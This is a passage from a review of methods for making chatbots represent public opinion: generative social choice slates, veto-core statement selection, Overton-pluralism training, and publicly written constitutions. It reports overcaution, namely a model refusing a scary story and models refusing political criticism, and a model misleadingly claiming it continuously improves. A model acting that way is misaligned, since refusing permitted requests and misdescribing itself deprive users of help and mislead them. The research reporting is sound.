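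A match or mismatch with a poll also does not show where a model's opinions came from. Liu and colleagues used models with opposite leans to answer 5,000 questions from each of several ordinary tests, including a set of school mathematics problems, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models differed in the same direction as the models that supplied their training answers, even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who found such a lean in a survey could search the preference data for its source without finding it, because the lean had come from another model's answers to mathematics problems.

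## Methods that aim at representation question by question

A model trained on poll results can be close to public opinion on average but far from it on the question someone asks. Some researchers instead work on one question at a time. They collect people's opinions on that question, then look for a text that represents those people. Several of these methods have proofs that apply to that single question.

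### A short list of statements

Generative social choice turns opinions that people have written in their own words into a short list of statements, called a slate. Fish, Gölz and colleagues designed it for questions without a fixed list of options (*Generative Social Choice*, 2023). In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, people could vote only to leave the European Union or to remain, although a compromise might have had more support. A language model can write statements that nobody has proposed and predict how each participant would rate them.

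The method promises balanced justified representation. Suppose that 100 people are to get five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. The slate meets the condition if there is some way of assigning 20 people to each statement that leaves no group of 20 or more with a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain threshold, and all of them rate their assigned statements below it. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, the condition rules out any group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\theta$ for which

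$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad\text{for everyone } i \text{ in } S$$

Here $u_i(\alpha)$ is person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ is the statement assigned to that person. The alternative $\alpha$ can be any statement, including one nobody has written.

The threshold has to be the same for the whole group. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4, and a new statement would raise ten people's ratings from 3 to 4 and another ten people's from 1 to 3. All 20 would be better off, but they have no valid complaint, because the first ten already rate their assigned statement as highly as the second ten would rate the new one. Fish and colleagues show that a stricter condition, which counts every such improvement as a valid complaint, could be impossible to satisfy.

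Suppose residents of the city that splits 50, 30 and 20 percent over car-free streets feel represented only by a statement of their own position. A slate of ten must then contain five statements for broad expansion, three for expansion with exemptions and two for current access. A slate of five must contain at least two, one and one, respectively, and the fifth statement can support any position. A view with 2 percent support is guaranteed a place only if the slate has at least 50 statements.

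### How the algorithm builds a slate

The algorithm puts two kinds of query to a language model. For a discriminative query, the model predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement. For a generative query, the model is given a group of people and a number $r$, and returns the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If $r$ is 20, the model has to find a statement that at least 20 members of the group would rate highly.

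For 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It uses a generative query to find the statement with the best 20th-highest rating among the people who remain, and adds it to the slate.
2. It predicts how each remaining person would rate the statement, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest ratings, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats these steps until the slate has five statements.

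If the answers to the queries are always correct, no group can end up with a valid complaint. Suppose that 20 people did have one, with threshold $\theta$. At the start of the round in which the algorithm first set aside any of them, all 20 were still present, so there was a statement that 20 people would rate at $\theta$ or higher. The algorithm chose a statement that did at least as well, so everyone assigned to it rated it at $\theta$ or higher. At least one of the people assigned to it belonged to the group and so has no complaint, which contradicts the assumption.

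The generative query needs information about every remaining participant, which may be more than a model can read at once. Fish and colleagues prove that a model that can consider only 16 of the 100 people at a time can't guarantee the result, however many queries it makes. Their worst cases are artificial, where each of a vast number of statements appeals to one arbitrary set of people. If opinions have more structure than that, the model can work from a random sample of participants. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, but it needs to be about 16 times as large when the number of statements on the slate doubles.

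### What people thought of the slates

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Participants described their views in detail and rated six example statements. The team predicted participants' ratings of new statements using a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, partly because Santurkar and colleagues had found that RLHF models were more biased towards some groups' opinions.

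A fresh sample of 100 residents then rated the five finished statements. The team assigned 20 residents to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the 100, 75 said their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

The topic probably made this easier, because people largely agreed about it. Four of the five statements called for privacy and user control, and the fifth for truthfulness. In the first survey, 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy, data security or user control themselves.

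A second trial, in August 2024, dealt with abortion. Three of the statements supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. In a fresh sample of 100 people, 84 chose one of the top two levels on a seven-level scale. The team also gave GPT-4o all the first group's written answers and had it produce five statements in a single step. When the same 100 people rated these, 78 chose one of the top two levels, so most of the success didn't depend on the algorithm.

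The team also checked each slate for valid complaints, using the other slate's statements as the alternatives. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the single-step slate, both well below the 20 needed for a valid complaint. However, each check covered only five alternatives, whereas the guarantee covers every possible statement.

### Guarantees that allow for errors

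The proof assumes perfect answers to the queries, but GPT-4o made errors. In tests on the abortion data, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7 percent of the time.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a successor also called *Generative Social Choice*, prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. Let $\beta$ be the largest possible error in a predicted rating. The generative query may return a statement with only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best statement would have, and its supporters may rate it up to $\delta$ points lower. A fourth number, $\mu$, allows for a model that misjudges the length of its statements, and equals 1 if there is no such error. The algorithm then rules out complaints only from groups that are at least

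$$\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$$

times the usual size, and only if every member rates their assigned statement more than $2\beta + \delta$ points below the threshold.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4, predictions can be wrong by one point, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and there are no other errors. In the case with 100 people and five statements, a group now needs 25 members. Even if all 25 would rate another statement 4, they have no valid complaint if at least one of them rates their own assigned statement 2 or higher. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the loss of $2\beta + \delta$ points, and that the required group size can be reduced only slightly.

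Their version also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. A view that 90 percent of people hold should take up about 90 percent of the words. If each side of a 90–10 split got one statement of equal length, readers might think the two views were equally common.

Boehmer and colleagues built a system called PROSE on this algorithm. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's slates scored better than those of four simpler methods, including a single prompt to GPT-4o. However, the ratings also came from GPT-4o rather than from people. By those ratings, 5 to 19 percent of the alternative statements the team sampled would still have given some group a valid complaint under the exact condition.

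### One statement that no group can veto

A slate can include conflicting statements, but sometimes a group needs a single statement that expresses its common ground. The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, drafts such statements. As Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, members of the group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The machine does this four times, then the members rank the four winners themselves, and the same voting rule determines the final choice. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, groups that used the machine moved towards a common position.

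The Schulze voting rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so a narrow majority can override everyone else. Suppose that the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and that people consider the neutral ones interchangeable. If 51 percent prefer the insult, the rule selects it. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but Chooi and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every group discussion.

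They use the proportional veto core, an idea that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, which gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 30 percent of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 70 percent of all the alternatives. Because a language model can write endlessly many statements, Chooi and colleagues measure a set of alternatives by how often the model writes them. A group $T$, out of $n$ people, can block a statement if there is a set $S$ of statements that everyone in the group prefers to it, and

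$$\mu_D(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_D(S)$ is the chance that the model writes a statement from $S$, $\varepsilon$ makes blocking slightly harder, and the core is the set of statements that no group can block. In the insult example, a minority of 5 percent prefers the other 99 percent of statements. It needs only 95 percent plus $\varepsilon$ to block, so it can block the insult if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.04.

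Which statements are in the core depends on what the model tends to write. Suppose that 50 percent of a city's residents prefer broad expansion, then exemptions, while 30 percent prefer exemptions, then broad expansion, and 20 percent prefer current access, then exemptions. If 50 percent of the model's statements support broad expansion, 30 percent support exemptions and 20 percent support current access, the core includes both broad expansion and exemptions. If the shares are instead 20, 60 and 20 percent, the core includes only exemptions. The half of residents who prefer exemptions to broad expansion can now block broad expansion because 60 percent of the statements support exemptions.

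The developer's choice of model and prompt can therefore change the outcome without any change in people's opinions. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the participants. They suggest, among other options, picking a person at random and having the model write from that person's point of view.

### Finding a statement in the core

The algorithm has the language model write a large number of statements, then repeatedly picks a participant at random and removes the remaining statement that this person likes least. The last statement left is the result.

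To see why this protects minorities, suppose 30 percent of participants prefer the same 75 percent of the statements to a statement X. While X remains, they will remove statements only from the other 25 percent, which includes X. Since they make about 30 percent of all removals, X will be removed before the end.

The final statement belongs to the core with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of statements at the start is

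$$\tau = \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\!\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\,\log\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 95 percent chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. No person could pick their least favourite from such a list. Participants could compare two statements at a time instead, but the whole procedure would take about 58 million comparisons, so a language model would have to predict almost all of the answers.

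Chooi and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can always succeed with fewer statements or fewer questions about people's least favourites. If there are only two statements and half the population prefers each, which one belongs to the core may depend on whether the model writes the first slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Telling these cases apart is like detecting a slightly biased coin, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about four times as many draws.

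This is a worst case, and much smaller samples worked well in Chooi and colleagues' simulations. They used GPT-5 mini to write 100 statements on each topic and rank them on behalf of 100 invented people. Each method had access to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The team then calculated the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the chosen statement would be in the core for all 100 people, so a lower number is better. These are the averages for abortion:

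| How the statement was produced | All kinds of people | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a veto rule like the one above | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Written by a model that knew only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Written by a model that had descriptions of the 20 people | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Picked at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The Schulze rule, a majority rule, scored 0.011 for the mixed population. That is much worse than the veto rule's score but still close to zero, so the Schulze rule did little harm to minorities in these simulations. The argument for the veto core depends mainly on cases that an average can hide.

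Among conservatives, a model given only the topic did worse than a random choice. The common ground it identified suited the mixed population but not conservatives. No real people took part in these tests, so they can't show whether participants would accept the chosen statements.

Even a statement in the core doesn't reflect a divided public in any of the three senses of pluralism. It may describe one compromise without mentioning the positions people hold or how many hold each.

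### Single responses that set out several views

A chatbot can also cover several views in one response, as Overton pluralism requires. A model can invent positions that nobody holds, so counting the views isn't enough to show that it has succeeded. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of Overton pluralism needs evidence that people in the relevant population support those views.

A benchmark can obtain such evidence by showing a response to people with different opinions and asking each whether it represents their view. Its coverage score could be the share of viewpoints whose holders say yes. If a response on car-free streets satisfies those who support broad expansion and those who support exemptions, but not those who support current access, it covers two of three viewpoints and 80 percent of residents. People can also object that a response mentions their view but caricatures it, which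 a simple count of the views mentioned would miss.

Evidence of this kind is scarce. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that combined a clear pluralist aim with data about a real population. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those tested coverage for particular countries or groups.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to cover more views without any special instruction in the prompt. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, started from a dataset of social situations, each with a list of perspectives on it. During training, the model responds to a situation with its own list of perspectives and a summary. A smaller model compares the two lists and matches perspectives that are similar in meaning, using each one at most once. The response then earns the reward

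$$R = a\,\frac{\text{reference perspectives matched}}{\text{all reference perspectives}} + b\,\frac{\text{distinct perspectives written}}{\text{all perspectives written}} + \text{a small bonus for format}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The second term discourages the model from repeating one view in different words.

The effect was large, at least by an automatic measure of whether responses contained the reference perspectives. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.6 on average before the new training, or 27.2 when explicitly instructed to include several perspectives. Training raised its score to 46.7 without that instruction. The trained model also did better than GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters.

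Fu and colleagues call their method a form of RLHF, but no rater chooses between responses. Another model wrote the list of perspectives that responses are scored against, and people only reviewed it. A high score therefore shows only that a response covers a list reviewers found acceptable, not that the list covers what the public thinks or that people would recognise their views in the response. A summary that treats one of the perspectives unfairly could still earn full marks for coverage.

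This approach is much easier to use in a chatbot than a slate or a veto procedure, because the trained model can answer a new question without consulting anyone. But it loses the guarantee of representation on each question because, like ordinary RLHF, it maximizes an average.

### What the guarantees need

The proofs about slates require a limit on the error in every query the algorithm uses, but tests of language models usually report averages. GPT-4o's average error was 0.93 points, but its errors could be much larger for some people. If those people share an unusual view, the errors could fall on the group the guarantee is supposed to protect.

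Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the same model may both write the statements and predict how people will rate them. A model that doesn't understand a group's position could fail to write a statement for it and then wrongly predict that the group likes the statements on offer, and nothing in the algorithm would reveal the mistake. Revel and Pénigaud argue that such results should help people understand one another's views but not settle decisions.

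For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants check the finished slate. Participants would vote on the slate and on statements that other participants had written, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. This protects participants from errors in the model's predictions, but only for the statements they voted on. It also takes more of their time.

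The proofs about slates also cover only the participants. The fresh samples in Fish and colleagues' trials are useful evidence that slates carry over to new people, but those people came from the same recruitment website as the original participants.

The greatest practical obstacle is that these methods need people's opinions on each question. In the abortion survey, participants typically took 26 minutes to give their opinions. At that rate, 100 people would spend about 43 hours in total on one question, and a chatbot's users ask about far more questions than a developer could survey people on this way.

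A language model might predict people's opinions on new questions from what they have already said. But Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions only on further statements about abortion, after it had read each participant's detailed views on abortion and their ratings of four similar statements. We can infer little from its accuracy on that test about whether it could predict the same person's opinion on an unrelated issue such as a bridge toll.

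A developer could instead build slates for a few hundred of the most contested questions and have the chatbot use them whenever one of those questions comes up. The chatbot would have to recognise that "Should my street be closed to traffic on Sundays?" resembles the survey question about car-free streets, and decide whether people's answers still apply. Residents who favour closing streets in the centre may not want it outside their own homes, and the survey wouldn't show how many feel that way.

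## Rules written by the public, and the case against mirroring opinion

The public could choose rules in advance for how a chatbot should handle certain kinds of question, instead of rating responses one at a time. A rule that the model should describe all sides of a political dispute, for example, would apply to car-free streets, a bridge toll and disputes that haven't started yet.

### How votes became 75 clauses

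Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, makes this possible. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model criticises and rewrites its own responses using these principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a reward model on this preference data and continue as in RLHF.

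Anthropic had compiled its own constitution, and in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the US public for another. They recruited 1,002 adults, a sample meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the survey company didn't track. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. The filter must have excluded a good part of the public, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

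Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree with a proposed rule, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own rules. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training can't implement, such as a duty to report crimes, which left 275 statements.

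To choose among these, software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement $s$ then received a score for group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score is the product of each group's estimated rate of agreement with the statement. If 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agree, the score is about 0.67. If 86 percent of both groups agree, the score is 0.74, although overall support is the same in both cases.

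Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged statements that repeated an idea and reworded each result as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting constitution has 75 clauses, which Sana and colleagues later used to test their sortition panels.

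With this cut-off, a statement needs the agreement of at least 72 percent of each group, so the scoring filters out questions that divide people. Participants voted on one rule that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither was included. A rule telling the model to recommend a broad expansion of car-free streets would score 0.25 if half of each group backed it.

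The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring does protect the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority spread across both. If 5 percent of each group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would still score 0.90.

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human preference data used to teach both models to be helpful. Raters' choices therefore still shaped the model trained on the public's rules.

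About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Raters who talked with both rated them similarly, and the largest gap, on harmlessness, means one model would win about 53 percent of comparisons. The model with the public's rules gave less biased answers on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

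It also matched public opinion slightly less well. On OpinionQA, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably in response to the clauses about impartiality in the public's rules.

The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's rules gave the evidence that it happened, while the other responded that it had no view. Some clauses had effects that voters may not have expected. The public's constitution calls for the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused to tell a very scary story about death. Another clause favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether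 it could learn new things, the model answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously improving, which is misleading because its training had ended.

These are hand-picked examples. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

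### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for views to compare with the document. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

These participants ranked responses rather than voting on rules. Each person received 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour may be a matter of opinion, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained the rankings. Three of the responses were meant to cover different realistic opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

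People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure depends on how the model interpreted the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement.

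A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the adopted changes included new guidelines on political content but not proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for adults.

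The reviewers weighed risks that participants would not have seen in a single response, such as mass manipulation through targeted political messages. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualized or segmented campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they go out. That rule may be well justified, but the justification is the company's. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In terms of Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, participants supplied evidence about the public's views, and the company kept the authority to decide.

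### What a written rule leaves open

A written rule is much easier to argue about than a set of ratings. A critic can point to the "least scary" clause and ask for its removal, but would have to search through thousands of ratings to find the cause of a model's tone after RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes this case for Constitutional AI, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to criticise the company's approach.

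But people can agree on a rule and still disagree about what it requires. Rules also conflict. Suppose one response about car-free streets sets out all three positions in detail, and another sums up the evidence in two sentences. Under the public's constitution, a response should give information "that reflects all sides of a situation", which favours the first, and "clear and concise answers", which favours the second.

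Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. In Constitutional AI, the model applies one principle at a time and draws a new one for each comparison. If there are $K$ clauses, all equally likely to come up, and the model applies each correctly, the first response wins with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} v_c$$

where $v_c$ is 1 if clause $c$ favours the first response, 0 if it favours the second, and ½ if it favours neither. Suppose 12 of the 75 clauses favour the detailed response, 6 favour the short one, and 57 are irrelevant. The detailed response then wins 54 percent of the time.

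The clauses now act as voters, so merging them into one score raises the same problems as merging people's votes. An idea that appears in several clauses gets several votes. For example, Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates partly to avoid this extra weight, but they acknowledge that equal weights are also wrong if people care more about some principles than others.

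### Measuring the room for judgment

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues call this room for judgment "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). To measure it, they used the 21 starting statements from the Polis exercise as principles and applied them to two public datasets of people's choices between responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one each principle favoured, if either.

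The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. On the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, which the paper calls consensus, or no principle favoured either response. In the latter case, a rater has as much freedom as if there were no principles. Adding principles may reduce the number of such pairs but would probably create more conflicts. Making the principles more specific may reduce conflicts but leave more pairs without guidance.

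When there was a consensus, the team measured how often a rater $a$ chose against it:

$$\mathrm{DA}(a) = \Pr\big(a \text{ chooses against the consensus} \mid \text{the principles agree and } a \text{ has a preference}\big)$$

People did so on 28.9 percent of these pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The people who made them weren't working from these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. Some of the disagreement may also come from GPT-4o's mistakes.

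When two principles conflict, a choice sides with one of them. The team used these results to give each principle a weight, with the same formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses for responses. In HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. That is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm. Buyl and colleagues then calculated how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order to people. A random ranking would reverse about half of them. The results for HH-RLHF were as follows:

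| Model | Choices against a consensus | Pairs of principles in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Reward model built on Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Mistral 7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 39.1% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
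| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |

The reward models learned people's priorities fairly well, but training the language models against them did not bring the language models' responses any closer to those priorities. Halpern and colleagues warned about this gap when they pointed out that users never interact with the reward model.

The evidence is limited because the team asked the language models which of two responses was better and did not examine the models' own writing. Llama 3's choices went against a consensus about two thirds of the time, more often than random choices would, so it may have been bad at the task. But the other models also ranked the principles quite differently from people, so sharing a list of rules doesn't ensure that people and models apply them the same way.

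### Whether a model should mirror opinion at all

Representing the public is the wrong aim for many questions. The moon landing happened, but a model that matched a survey would deny it in some of its answers because some people doubt it. On contested questions of value, a resident deciding how to vote on car-free streets may have little use for advice that only reflects the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Halpern and colleagues, who developed pairwise calibrated rewards, also think a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues. If a response could help someone manipulate voters, it may be best for the model not to give one.

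Protecting rights is a further reason not to mirror public opinion. Buyl and colleagues argue that fundamental rights should take precedence over other principles, and they object that freedom of expression consistently ranked below guidelines such as "be helpful". If they are right, that ranking would be unacceptable even if a representative sample of raters agreed with it.

Many people seem to want accuracy more than agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked to instruct a language model how to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, while most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter. The public's constitution also includes one clause about preferring facts to opinion and another about being objective "regardless of topic".

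The PRISM answers date from late 2023. They average 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention fairness may still care about it. Coding the answers also took a fair amount of judgment, and two people who independently coded the same sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Choosing a standard of neutrality

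People who ask for truthfulness mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some participants wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some the inclusion of unpopular views. These requests could lead to quite different answers on a question where most experts agree and a vocal minority doesn't.

Neutral wording has a similar problem. "Closing streets to cars" and "opening streets to pedestrians" can describe the same policy, but the first emphasizes what drivers lose and the second what pedestrians gain. Listing all sides requires deciding which views to include, and following the evidence requires deciding whose evidence counts. When Huang and colleagues asked the model with the public's rules whether climate change is real, its answer mixed two standards of neutrality. It declined to judge, then reported that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly holds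 that climate change is real, and finally left the truth to "human scientists and citizens".

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that social media companies presented themselves as neutral, although their decisions about what to remove or promote reflected value judgments. They see the same risk when AI companies claim to align models with "human values" without saying which ones.

Refusing to answer isn't automatically neutral either. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* that models that refuse to engage in political criticism may suppress expression in every product built on them. Its research suggests that developers could unintentionally be building applications that spread restrictions reflecting particular governments' efforts to stifle criticism. Users may not notice, because a bias in the underlying model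 is hard to detect from a single product.

A developer can accept these points and still prefer neutrality to mirroring opinion, because an imperfect standard can be better than none. The developer could also ask the public to choose the standard, as Huang and colleagues in effect did. A guarantee would then be about people's views on how a chatbot should handle disputes. The target population could be divided on car-free streets but agree almost unanimously that the model should not take a side.

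People disagree about these standards too, though perhaps less than about the disputes themselves. In the PRISM answers, some participants asked for guardrails and others rejected them. OpenAI found its largest gaps on subjects that included political content. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale noticed that people often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two responses can't record. This distinction suggests making a model neutral until a user asks for a particular perspective.

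The default would still matter a great deal because many users will never change it. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different value system. Someone would then have to choose those value systems and decide which default a new user starts with.
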